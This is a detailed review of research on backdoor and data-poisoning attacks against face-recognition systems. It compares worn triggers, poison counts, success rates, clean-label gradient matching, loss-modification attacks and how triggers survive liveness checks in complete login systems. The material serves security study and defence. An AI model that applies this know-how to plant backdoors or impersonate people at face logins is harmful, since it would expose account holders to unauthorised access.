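For the physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in red-framed reading glasses and then in black sunglasses, for a total of 50 photographs. To test one person, they trained the model on the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 photographs with the glasses pasted on. They then showed it the five photographs of the remaining person, whom it had never seen. Because each person's success rate was based on only five photographs, it could only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

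Results varied widely between wearers. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached a 100 per cent success rate after 40 poisoned photographs, half real and half pasted. The other three fell short even after 200. The reading glasses did worse. After 80 poisoned photographs, everyone had a success rate of at least 20 per cent, meaning at least one of the five angles worked. Chen and colleagues consider this a severe threat because an attacker can try several angles. That is fair for a door camera with no limit on attempts, but less so for a login that locks after a few failures.

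The clean layers of VGG-Face did not help here either. With the reading glasses, one person reached 100 per cent after 20 poisoned photographs on VGG-Face, while 200 had not been enough for the same person on DeepID. Results with the pasted glasses had suggested the opposite. The experiment shows that real glasses can work on a stranger to the model, but with only five wearers it gives little indication of how often they would.

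### Seven objects and three networks

Wenger and colleagues ran a larger test, using a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven trigger objects in the other 2,670. The objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The team then adapted three ready-made face networks, VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50, by replacing the last layer of each and retraining the last two layers.

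The table gives their results when a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on normal photographs, both as percentages averaged over the ten possible targets.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 10 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 10 / 99 |
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
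| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

The clean models' 10 per cent is presumably the target's own share of the test photographs, since the target was one of ten volunteers. Wenger and colleagues also pasted a digital square onto photographs and obtained 91, 98 and 100 per cent on the three networks, and the more effective worn objects did just as well.

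Only the sunglasses and the bandana had a high attack success rate and left accuracy nearly normal on most networks. When the trigger was dots or a tattoo, ResNet50 misidentified about one normal photograph in ten, up from one in a hundred. A company that tested its model before use would probably investigate that increase.

Unlike Chen and colleagues in their physical test, Wenger and colleagues drew the poisoned training photographs at random from the pictures of each object and tested on the rest, so the same ten people wore the same object in training and in testing. The high figures therefore apply to an insider who already appears in the training data wearing the object and labeled as the target. They don't measure how often a stranger would succeed.

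Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them heavily and added noise. Attacks with the sunglasses and bandana kept working even when these changes visibly reduced the model's normal accuracy, but for some smaller objects attack success and normal accuracy fell together. In a separate test, they used another phone to film participants wearing the bandana in a new setting, and 95 per cent of the faces taken from the video triggered the backdoor. These participants were again from the original group, but the result rules out the possibility that the model had learned only the backgrounds or the camera.

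### Why the earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings did poorly because of their position. Size does not explain the result, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. They first used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that a model's decision depends on, and found that even the model trained on earrings relied mainly on the middle of the face. They then edited the photographs to move the objects and trained new models. On VGG16, earrings succeeded 99 per cent of the time in the middle of the face and 69 per cent in their usual place. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck cut their success from 99 to 81 per cent, and the bandana's success fell from 98 to 72 per cent.

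On DenseNet, sunglasses worn on the neck succeeded 100 per cent of the time and a bandana there 95 per cent, but accuracy on normal photographs dropped to 82 and 64 per cent respectively. Wenger and colleagues found that models trained on off-face triggers often misidentified ordinary photographs of other people as the target. They attribute this to the model detecting the object poorly and instead linking the target's name to facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned pictures. Some of the measured successes would therefore have occurred without any object.

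The finding may depend on how Wenger and colleagues trained the models. They started with models that could already recognise faces and left the early layers unchanged when training on the poisoned photographs. A network trained entirely on those photographs might be more sensitive to the ears. However, many face systems crop images closely around the face, which would remove earrings or a neck scarf before the image reaches the model.

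### Fifty photographs or a quarter of the data?

Chen and colleagues say that about 50 poisoned photographs are enough, while Wenger and colleagues say that the attacker must control 15 to 25 per cent of the training data. Most of the gap comes from the difference in the size of their training sets.

Wenger and colleagues trained on 428 clean photographs, 80 per cent of their 535. Adding about 76 poisoned photographs makes 15 per cent of the training set poisoned, and adding about 143 makes it 25 per cent. The training set is so small that any useful number of poisoned photographs is a large share of it.

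The 57 poisoned photographs used by Chen and colleagues are about 0.01 per cent of the 600,000 in the collection. Each training pass drew only 115,470 photographs, but the poisoned share would usually be about the same. A person in the collection has about 470 pictures on average, so with 57 poisoned ones added, about 10 of the 90 drawn under that name would be poisoned. If all 57 were drawn, the share would be 0.05 per cent.

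Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, trained a model on 100 people, ten of whom were volunteers with real accessories. In one comparison test, they gave false labels to photographs of a volunteer wearing real sunglasses. A poison rate of 0.29 per cent, or 30 photographs, was enough for the attack to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

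| Study | Poisoned photographs | Share of the training set | Share of the pictures with the target's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pasted glasses | 57 | 0.01% | about 11% for an average target |
| Wenger and colleagues, real objects | 76 to 143 | 15 to 25% | 64 to 77% |
| Dao and colleagues, real sunglasses | 30 | 0.29% | about 10% |

The poisoned share of the training set varies between studies by a factor of up to about 2,500, while the number of poisoned photographs varies by a factor of five at most. The comparison is loose because the studies used different networks and objects, and Dao and colleagues needed the sunglasses to work for only one wearer. Still, these results give no reason to think that an attacker must poison a quarter of a company's data.

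Wenger and colleagues' own follow-up tests support the same conclusion. They added 65 public figures to their ten volunteers, chose the target from among the public figures, and poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs but none of the public figures'. If each public figure had about 100 photographs, the poisoned ones would be around 2 per cent of the total. Sunglasses still succeeded 100 per cent of the time, the bandana 98 per cent and the tattoos 97 to 99 per cent, but the dots fell to 85 per cent and the white tape to 68 per cent. In a few more tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95 per cent.

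### Pasted objects as a substitute for real ones

An attacker can save a lot of work by pasting sunglasses onto existing photographs instead of photographing people wearing them. Wenger and colleagues tested this with the sunglasses and the bandana, and found that models trained on pasted objects responded to the real ones about as well as to pasted ones. They concluded that edited photographs are a sufficient substitute.

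Dao and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor planted with edited photographs depends heavily on how much of the network the developer retrains. When they trained only the last layer, training photographs with pasted-on sunglasses gave a 73 per cent success rate when tested with real sunglasses, compared with 99 per cent for training photographs of real sunglasses. When they retrained all the layers, the rate for pasted sunglasses fell to 17 per cent, while the rate for real ones stayed above 99. With all layers retrained, the gap was smaller for a fake beard, at 60 per cent for training photographs with a pasted-on beard and 100 per cent for those with a beard actually worn.

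Their explanation is that a pasted object is the same picture every time, so the model can memorise its exact pixels. Real sunglasses look different in each photograph, so the model has to learn something more general. A network with fixed early layers is less able to memorise pixels, because those layers already represent pasted and real sunglasses similarly. This would explain why Wenger and colleagues succeeded, since they retrained only the last two layers and also poisoned a much larger share of the data. It also fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who trained DeepID from scratch. In their attack with faint pasted glasses, real glasses worked only after they mixed in real photographs.

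A test that uses pasted triggers in both the training and test photographs can seriously overstate the danger from a worn object. An attack that does poorly with pasted training photographs might still work if the attacker instead uses real photographs of a few willing friends wearing the object.

### Objects that look like the trigger

In Chen and colleagues' tests, glasses other than the trigger never set off the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, photographed their subjects in 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery, and found that more than half of them set off the bandana backdoor over 50 per cent of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that did so most often.

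The sunglasses backdoor was much more selective. The 26 accessories set it off about 20 per cent of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their normal photographs, so the model learned not to associate glasses in general with the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed these three people from the training data and retrained the model, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

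This probably explains Chen and colleagues' result too, since a collection of 1,283 people is bound to include many who wear glasses. How secret a trigger stays depends on the rest of the training data. An attacker can keep it more secret by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, which greatly reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

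### Correct labels and no visible trigger

All these attacks leave evidence in the training data, namely photographs of people wearing a certain accessory and labeled with the wrong name. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker could avoid both the false labels and the visible accessory. They took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with seven accessories, then slightly altered some genuine photographs of the target and left the labels unchanged. The 2026 study is a later version of this work.

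Their most successful method in the first version, gradient matching, builds on the fact that each training photograph pushes the model's parameters in some direction. The attacker is a person on the list who has photographs of himself in the sunglasses. On his own copy of the model, he works out the direction in which training would push the parameters if those photographs carried the target's name. He then adjusts the pixels of the target's photographs until training on them pushes in nearly the same direction. If *g* is the push from the altered photographs and *h* the push from the mislabelled ones, the method minimises

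1 − (g · h) / (|g| × |h|)

This is the cosine distance used to compare embeddings. When it is zero, the altered photographs move the model in exactly the direction that the mislabelled sunglasses photographs would have, even though the altered photographs are all correctly labelled and nobody in them wears the sunglasses.

The attack is less reliable when the changes to the photographs are smaller. In the first version, Dao and colleagues changed a tenth of the target's photographs and tested five pairs of attacker and target. When each pixel could change by up to about 16 of 255 brightness levels, the success rate was 98 to 100 per cent for every pair. With half that allowance, it ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. Larger changes are easier to see in a face, so making the attack more reliable also makes it harder to hide.

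The later version has 12,675 clean photographs of 100 people and refines the methods. With 30 altered photographs and sunglasses as the trigger, gradient matching succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time when the developer retrained all the layers. A method that needs less computation, which makes the target's photographs resemble the sunglasses photographs in the model's internal description, reached 99.3 per cent. Simply adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses never worked. When Dao and colleagues enlarged the pixel changes, the outline of the sunglasses was visible, so the altered photographs do contain the trigger, in a form that people overlook.

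The test used all the photographs of the attacker in sunglasses, including the half that had been used to make the poison. This is a small flaw, because even if every failure came from the other half, the success rate there would be about 98 per cent. A more serious limit is that the later version reports only one randomly chosen pair of people for each face accessory.

The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the network's design. In tests with pictures of animals and a tennis ball as the trigger, poison made for one network design succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on any other. Poison made for four designs at once succeeded between 87 and 94 per cent of the time on three of them and 37 per cent on the fourth. The attacker must also be able to alter the target's stored photographs, and the backdoor is meant to work for only one wearer. Dao and colleagues are right that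 this is a powerful way to get past a human reviewer, but it suits an insider with access to files much better than someone who can only contribute pictures.

*Narcissus* (2023) instead computes a trigger pattern from the target's photographs and unrelated public pictures, and anyone can then use the pattern. The attack poisons at most 0.05 per cent of the training set, keeps the labels correct and reportedly works with the trigger in the physical world. In the first version of their paper, Dao and colleagues objected that *Narcissus* gives too little detail about the design and data of its physical tests to support firm conclusions. The pattern is also conspicuous, which is a drawback if someone has to wear it in front of a security camera.

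### Triggers that are already in the data

For one of the five pairs in the 2024 study, the model mistook the attacker in sunglasses for the target 26 per cent of the time even before any poisoning. Adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses raised this to 82 per cent, but had no effect on the other four pairs. Dao and colleagues think that the target's own eyeglasses happened to resemble the sunglasses. When they removed the training photographs with the strongest resemblance, the effect largely disappeared. An attacker who can choose among several targets might therefore look for one with a distinctive accessory and buy something similar.

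Such weaknesses are common in image models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that the researchers downloaded from the internet and did not poison. An attacker would still have to find a backdoor whose trigger a person can wear.

Public datasets also contain ready-made material for planting a backdoor. The ten-volunteer face collection had taken months to assemble, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear together (*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, 2022). Their program builds a network in which each point is a kind of object and the strength of each link is the number of photographs that show both objects. A good trigger has many strong links. Jeans, for example, appear alongside scarves,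 guitars, skateboards, motorcycles and high heels. From the objects linked to the trigger, the program then picks those that seldom appear with one another, so that the model will not confuse them.

The attacker plants the backdoor by changing only labels, without taking or editing any pictures. If the attacker relabels every photograph of a guitar with jeans as some other object, the model learns to give that label when jeans appear in a picture. Wenger and Bhattacharjee's team report that the resulting models behave like those trained on specially taken photographs. The study shows that public data can supply physical triggers, but its models recognised objects rather than faces, so it does not establish how many suitable triggers a face collection holds.

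In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) proposed using a facial expression as the trigger. CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, has labels for expressions such as a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth. Their design trains the model on expressionless photographs with true names and on photographs with the chosen expression under the target's name. They had passport gates in mind, where a traveller who is told to take off glasses can still move an eyebrow. A smile would be a poor trigger in an office, where people would set off the backdoor all day. It would work better where everyone else is told to keep a neutral expression.

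### What a fixed list leaves open

All the face models in these experiments choose from a fixed list of people, whereas most logins do not. The list gives the attacker a name to use and can also make it easier to count an attack as successful. Wenger and colleagues and Dao and colleagues judged success by the name the model chose, but a login also requires a sufficiently close match. Chen and colleagues came closer to this by setting a probability threshold of 0.85. However, that probability was divided among the listed names, so a weak match could pass if the face matched everyone else on the list even less.

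In Chen and colleagues' VGG-Face tests, and in Dao and colleagues' tests that trained only the last layer, the backdoor was entirely in the layer that assigns names. A system that enrols new users would discard that layer. Retraining more of the network also changes the feature extractor, but none of these experiments measured whether a stranger wearing the trigger glasses would then match the stored record of someone who was not in the training data.

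## Laboratory tests on systems that enrol new users

A customer who enrols after training has no label in the training data for the attacker to use. The attacker can instead use the label of someone in the data, such as a celebrity whose pictures came from the web. But the trigger then leads to a region of the embedding space that usually contains no customer's record. A stranger wearing the trigger glasses will match nobody unless a customer's record happens to lie nearby or someone deliberately puts one there.

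### Moving a classifier attack to an open system

Voth and colleagues tested how badly the older attacks carry over. They trained four well-known face models as classifiers on 5 to 100 people, with poisoned examples in the data, and then used the models for open-set recognition. The table gives results for two of the models after training on 100 people, at a threshold that lets in 1 ordinary impostor in 1,000. Each cell gives the percentage of genuine comparisons that the model rejected, then the percentage of trigger pictures that failed to match the target.

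| Trigger | ArcFace | MagFace |
|---|---|---|
| Real sunglasses | 51 / 54 | 53 / 82 |
| Pasted sunglasses | 57 / 23 | 83 / 95 |
| Hat | 52 / 27 | 56 / 76 |
| Red square | 66 / 35 | 88 / 99 |

Pasted sunglasses on ArcFace had the highest success rate, at 77 per cent, but that model also rejected more than half of the genuine comparisons, so it would not have been put into service. Real sunglasses on ArcFace succeeded 46 per cent of the time. Their success rate rose to 96 per cent at a threshold loose enough to admit one impostor in ten, but an attacker would have little need for a backdoor into such a system.

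The poison may not be the main cause of the damage. In the tests with real sunglasses, ArcFace rejected 97 per cent of genuine comparisons after training on 5 people and 51 per cent after training on 100. Retraining a model to tell a few people apart seems to remove much of its ability to tell everyone else apart, and this would presumably happen without poison too. The experiment therefore does not show whether false labels would work in a training set with thousands of people.

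### Writing the target into the loss

Voth and colleagues' own attack changes the loss that training minimises. Dane (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a bachelor's thesis on the same method, describes a loss with two parts. One part keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, and the other teaches it the malicious response. A simple loss of this kind might be:

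total loss = Σ |f(x) − f₀(x)|² + λ × Σ |f(x′) − c|²

Here f(x) is the model's embedding of an ordinary picture x, and f₀(x) is the original, clean model's embedding of the same picture. The picture x′ contains the trigger, c is a point the attacker chooses, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum penalises changes to ordinary embeddings, so the model can still compare strangers. The second pulls the embedding of every face with the trigger towards c. The attacker does not need identity labels, because the formula does not use them. In principle, c could be the embedding of one victim, if the attacker has a photograph of that person.

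Dane calls the method highly effective on open-set systems, and Voth and colleagues used it to backdoor several face models with both physical and digital triggers. But it requires a far more powerful attacker, who must control the training procedure as well as the data. A supplier who trains the model has that control, unlike someone who only contributes photographs to a dataset, and Dane points out that companies often outsource training.

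### Why the attacker needs an accomplice

Le Roux and colleagues asked whether poisoned data could plant a backdoor without any change to the loss. In their main attack, which is all-to-one, an accomplice enrols after training while wearing the trigger, and someone else who wears it then logs in as the accomplice.

The two-number embeddings from the first worked example can illustrate this, again with invented figures and a threshold of 0.70. Clara, the accomplice, enrols wearing the trigger glasses, and the system stores the embedding (−4, 3).

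| At the camera | Embedding | Compared with | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben in the glasses | (−3, 4) | Clara's record | 0.96 | accepted |
| Ben in the glasses | (−3, 4) | Anna's record, (4, 3) | 0 | rejected |
| Clara without the glasses | (0, 5) | Clara's record | 0.60 | rejected |

Ben can get into Clara's account but not Anna's, because Anna enrolled normally. Clara now needs the glasses to log in to her own account. The attacker gains only the access the accomplice already has, which might be worth a lot at a laboratory door and much less at a bank. The attack fails if whoever supervises enrolment asks Clara to take the glasses off.

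### Poisoning the data alone

Le Roux and colleagues tested five extractor designs: GhostFaceNet, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet. They trained the extractors on MS1MV2, a public collection of about 5.8 million photographs of some 85,000 people, using three large-margin losses.

The three losses set the margin in different ways. Suppose a photograph of Anna lies 40 degrees from her reference direction and 50 degrees from Clara's. ArcFace adds a fixed angle to the first figure. If that angle is 20 degrees, the photograph counts as 60 degrees from Anna's direction, which is farther than it is from Clara's, so training keeps moving it closer to Anna's. SphereFace multiplies the 40-degree angle instead, and CosFace subtracts a fixed amount from its cosine. All three losses make each person's photographs cluster tightly.

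The embeddings of poisoned photographs that share a label also cluster tightly, which the two-step attack requires. At a similarity threshold of 0.50, two embeddings match if they are within 60 degrees of each other. Any two embeddings within 30 degrees of the reference direction will therefore match, even if the photographs show different people.

In the poison-label version, Le Roux and colleagues pasted a trigger, either the small random patch or the whole-face wave pattern, onto random photographs and gave them all one person's label. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, all five designs matched 100 per cent of trigger-bearing pairs of different people on each of seven public test sets. This shows that false labels alone can backdoor an open-set extractor if the training set is large and varied, which the classifier tests had left open.

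The effect on normal users was small. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, ResNet50's false rejection rate fell from 5.8 to 5.4 per cent with either trigger. This improvement probably came from extra training rather than the backdoor, because Le Roux and colleagues made the poisoned extractors by training the clean ones for another 70 passes. A clean extractor with the same extra training would have been a fairer comparison, since the improvement may hide a small increase in false rejections caused by the backdoor. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, however, the patch backdoor raised MobileFaceNet's false rejection rate from 15.3 to 20.1 per cent.

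When the poisoned training images had correct labels, the results were much weaker. The patch succeeded between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent of the time on four of the designs, and on IRSE50 the training spoiled normal recognition. The wave's success rate ranged from 6 per cent, for ResNet50 on one test set, to 84 per cent, for RobFaceNet on another.

The clean-label attacks may have failed as much because they used so few poisoned pictures as because the labels were correct. The average person in MS1MV2 has about 68 pictures. If the clean-label poison rate of 0.3 is a share of one person's pictures, roughly 20 carried the trigger, compared with 290,000 in the poison-label attack.

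### Triggers that work without any poison

A high success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger fails on a clean extractor. Le Roux and colleagues' tests of complete systems allow a rough check, because some of them used a clean extractor on faces that carried a trigger meant for the liveness model. The table gives the percentage of pairs of different people that the extractor matched when both faces carried the trigger, counting only faces that passed the earlier stages.

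| Extractor | Patch, clean model | Patch, false labels | Wave, clean model | Wave, correct labels | Wave, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 4.6 | 97.5 | 66.6 | 73.5 | 96.1 |
| IRSE50 | 0.5 | 95.6 | 21.0 | 39.5 | 48.0 |
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| ResNet50 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 95.6 |
| RobFaceNet | 11.5 | 97.9 | 95.5 | 93.8 | 95.7 |

The check is imperfect because the clean-model tests used pictures of printed or replayed faces and a smaller patch. The photographs also differ from those in the seven test sets, so these figures can be compared only with one another. Even so, the patch results clearly indicate a learned backdoor, though the wave results often don't. On RobFaceNet, poisoning made almost no difference, presumably because a wave over the whole face hides most of what distinguishes one person from another.

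The same doubt applies to the only clean-label attack that succeeded every time, which Le Roux and colleagues tested on MobileFaceNet. Its trigger was the computed mask that gives its wearers similar embeddings on clean models. In the complete systems, a mask of this kind caused 97.1 per cent of pairs to match with the clean extractor and 97.5 per cent with the extractor poisoned by the clean-label attack.

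Glasses matter more for an attacker who wants to look ordinary. When Le Roux and colleagues pasted the same glasses onto different people, the clean extractors matched from 24 per cent of pairs (IRSE50) to 80 per cent (RobFaceNet). An accomplice who enrols in conspicuous glasses on an untampered system might therefore be able to share the account with some strangers who wear the same pair. Researchers testing a glasses backdoor on an open system need this baseline, or they will blame the poison for matches that the glasses produce by themselves.

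### How many photographs it takes

Le Roux and colleagues then lowered the poison rate to see where the attack would fail. They used MobileFaceNet, the patch and false labels. The middle column shows the number of poisoned photographs at each rate, assuming a training set of 5.8 million.

| Poison rate | Poisoned photographs | Attack success, lowest to highest of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 100% |
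| 0.01 | 58,000 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 99.9 to 100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 96.1 to 99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 99.5 to 100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.4 to 4.2% |

The smallest successful attack used about 2,900 photographs, roughly 50 times the 57 in Chen and colleagues' pasted-glasses test. An attack with about 580 photographs failed, although that was ten times the number in Chen and colleagues' test and about the same share of the training set as theirs. The widely repeated figure of 50 photographs therefore does not apply to an open-set extractor of this kind.

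Even in the attack that failed, about 90 per cent of the pictures under the target's name were poisoned, assuming the target had an average number of genuine photographs. About 11 per cent was enough in Chen and colleagues' data, so competition from genuine photographs cannot explain the failure. The difference could come from the larger batches, the smaller trigger, or the harder test, in which the model had to match people it had never seen. No experiment has separated these causes.

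The floor lies somewhere between 580 and 2,900 photographs. It is not a fixed number, because that range comes from one extractor, one trigger and one batch size. The rate of 0.001 did slightly worse than 0.0005, so differences of a few points between training runs mean little.

An attack at this floor would be easy to spot by counting photographs, because the target's name would have about 2,900 poisoned pictures in a collection where the average person has 68. Le Roux and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the number of pictures per person. Dao and colleagues' 30 mislabelled photographs would pass such a limit, but their attack worked on a system that recognised a fixed list of 100 people.

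### A trigger for every account

Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways to create a universal trigger, which would let an attacker work without an accomplice. In the first, they pasted the trigger onto random photographs and shuffled the labels. In the second, they kept the labels and added the penalty that draws trigger embeddings towards clean ones, which again requires control of the training procedure. They then compared a face wearing the trigger with the ordinary faces of other people.

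No attack succeeded more than 15.2 per cent of the time, and most stayed close to zero. The highest figure probably overstates the trigger's effect, though a trigger that really opened 15 per cent of accounts would be a disaster for a bank. The 15.2 per cent result comes from GhostFaceNet, the least accurate design, on a test set that pairs frontal views with profiles. The same model got 7.4 per cent of ordinary pairs wrong on that set, so some of the trigger's apparent successes were probably ordinary errors. On an easier test set, where the model got 0.8 per cent of ordinary pairs wrong, the trigger succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time.

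Models trained on the shuffled labels did, however, match two people between 95.5 and 100 per cent of the time when both wore the trigger, which makes a working all-to-one backdoor. This is probably because, with random labels, the face wearing the trigger doesn't help the model predict the label. The model then does best by responding the same way to every picture with the trigger, so the embeddings of those pictures cluster together.

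Shuffled labels weaken the case for relying on a limit per person, because they spread the poison over thousands of names and no single name need stand out. But Le Roux and colleagues reported the minimum amount of poison only for the version with one label, and the shuffled version may need more. The shuffled patch also mostly stopped working in their complete systems.

### Earlier attacks on paired networks

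An older design, the Siamese network, did allow a universal attack. In this design, two identical copies of a model each take one picture, and the system decides whether the pictures show the same person. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, trained such a network to report a match whenever either picture showed the attacker. The trigger was the attacker's own face, with no accessory. The attack was meant to work against any enrolled user, including people who enrolled after the attacker had planned it.

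*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that a poison rate of 0.01 gave a success rate above 90 per cent and an accuracy of 94 per cent on normal pairs. The attacker designed and trained the network, so this attack again required much more control than data poisoning alone. The accuracy is also modest by current standards. Le Roux and colleagues' clean extractors scored between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent on one of the two test sets that Guo and colleagues used.

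The success of this attack is consistent with the 15.2 per cent ceiling. A network trained to compare pairs of faces can learn to accept any pair that contains a particular face, whereas an extractor has to give the attacker a single embedding. How a system makes its final comparison may therefore determine whether a universal backdoor is possible. Researchers have also tried universal triggers on voice systems.

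Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) later tested physical triggers on paired networks in *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers*. They started with FaceNet, a ready-made face model, and retrained only its last linear layer. They gave the layer two tasks, producing correct embeddings for normal pictures and reacting to poisoned ones, and added the two outputs together. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.001 per cent. Unlike the last layer of a classifier, this layer helps produce the embedding, so a backdoor in it stays in use when new users enrol. But as with Voth and colleagues' method, someone has to build the altered model and persuade the victim to install it.

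In a one-to-one backdoor, which is narrower, the attacker chooses one impostor and one victim before training, and the trigger makes the impostor match the victim. Le Roux and colleagues put the work of Unnervik and colleagues in this group, and their example of Bruce Lee passing as Rowan Atkinson fits it. The attack needs no accomplice, which makes it more useful against a named person than an all-to-one backdoor, but it does not work against customers the attacker did not choose in advance.

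### Worn objects on an open system

Le Roux and colleagues edited the patch, wave and mask into photographs. The sticky note was the only worn or held object they tested with a poisoned extractor, and they tried it in a complete system. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) used triggers closer to ordinary accessories, namely green glasses and bandanas. The experimenters poisoned about 5,000 photographs, or 1 per cent of a set of about 500,000 showing 10,575 people. They tested the model on a separate collection of 5,749 people and concluded that the attack remained highly effective in physical conditions.

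Their glasses and bandanas looked different from one picture to the next, so the trigger was fixed only in that it was always the same kind of object. That variety may have helped, since Dao and colleagues' fully retrained models, which were trained on identical pasted sunglasses, responded poorly to real ones.

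## Tests of complete face-login systems, including liveness checks

Before a picture reaches a poisoned extractor, it goes through a detector, an alignment step and a liveness check, each of which can reject the face or distort the trigger. In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2025), the first version of *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues measured how often triggers get through these steps. They combined two detectors, two liveness models and five extractors into 20 complete systems and tried 15 attacks, poisoning at most one model per system.

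### What each stage does to the trigger

The detector receives the whole camera picture at 640 by 640 pixels and marks five points on each face: the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. A trigger that stopped the detector from finding the face would end the attack at this stage, but this rarely happened. The detection score, averaged over the 20 systems, was 99.4 per cent for ordinary faces and at least 96.3 per cent for faces with a trigger aimed at a later stage. Some triggers moved the marked points slightly. Pasted glasses raised the average error from 15 to 23 pixels.

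Alignment then resamples the face, which blurs fine detail, and fills any empty area with grey. For one attack on the liveness models, Le Roux and colleagues computed a small patch whose pixel pattern strongly activates a single neuron. The patch worked every time on faces that were already aligned. But in the complete systems, the liveness models accepted 14.5 per cent of spoofs with the patch and 12.4 per cent without it. The team suspects that alignment destroyed the pattern.

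Alignment can also set off a backdoor by accident. One GhostFaceNet extractor, trained with a patch and shuffled labels, had normal accuracy on ready-cropped photographs. In complete systems, it matched about 99 per cent of pairs of different people, with or without the patch, possibly because it responded to the grey filling. An operator would immediately notice so many false matches, and results on a harder public test set had already shown that the model had not trained properly.

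The liveness check was the main obstacle for small triggers. On average, the clean liveness models accepted 89.8 per cent of ordinary live faces but only 20.3 per cent of live faces with the random-pixel patch. Nobody had trained them to look for backdoors, so they probably rejected the patch because a pasted square of random colours looks more like a print or a screen than like skin. They accepted 76.1 per cent of live faces with the whole-face wave.

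Whatever is left of the trigger then reaches the extractor.

### Survival rate

Le Roux and colleagues combine these stages into a survival rate, the share of attack attempts that pass all of them:

survival rate = detection rate × liveness pass rate × match rate

The match rate is the success rate of the all-to-one attack, with the trigger on both faces, among faces that passed the earlier stages. The detection rate is actually a score that also penalises false alarms, but it is so close to 1 that the penalty makes little difference.

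The table works through two attacks on a system made up of the detector MobileNetV1, the liveness model AENet and the extractor MobileFaceNet.

| | Patch, poisoned extractor | Glasses, poisoned liveness model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the poisoned model alone | 100% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Liveness pass rate | 0.205 | 0.866 |
| Match rate | 0.978 | 0.625 |
| Survival rate | 0.198 | 0.525 |
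| Left after each stage, of 1,000 attempts | 990, 203, 198 | 970, 840, 525 |

The patch backdoor works on almost all faces that reach the extractor, but four in five faces do not reach it. Testing the extractor alone would therefore give a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, although the attack succeeds against the complete system only about 20 per cent of the time.

The glasses attack fails most often at the clean extractor, which matches pairs only because both faces have the same glasses. The test used prints and screen replays as login pictures because the backdoor is meant to make the liveness model accept a spoof.

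The survival rate applies only once an accomplice has enrolled. If enrolment includes the same liveness check, the accomplice's chance of passing with the patch is also only about 20 per cent per try. The chance that both people pass on their first try is then about 4 per cent. Repeated tries would raise both figures, unless the system locks after a few failures.

The next table gives average survival rates over the systems tested, as percentages. The wave would be hard to wear.

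| Poisoned model | Small trigger | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, taught to see a false face | 19.4 (patch) | 74.8 |
| Detector, taught to misplace the eyes and mouth | 8.9 (patch) | 36.5 |
| Liveness model | 36.5 (glasses), 2.4 (patch) | 61.0 |
| Extractor, false labels | 19.7 (patch) | 64.1 |
| None, computed adversarial mask | 24.3 | not tested |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the extractor may not be the best model to attack. In the last row, a computed mask used on a completely clean system survived slightly more often than the patch did with a poisoned extractor. The mask is much more conspicuous, but the attacker doesn't have to poison anything to use it.

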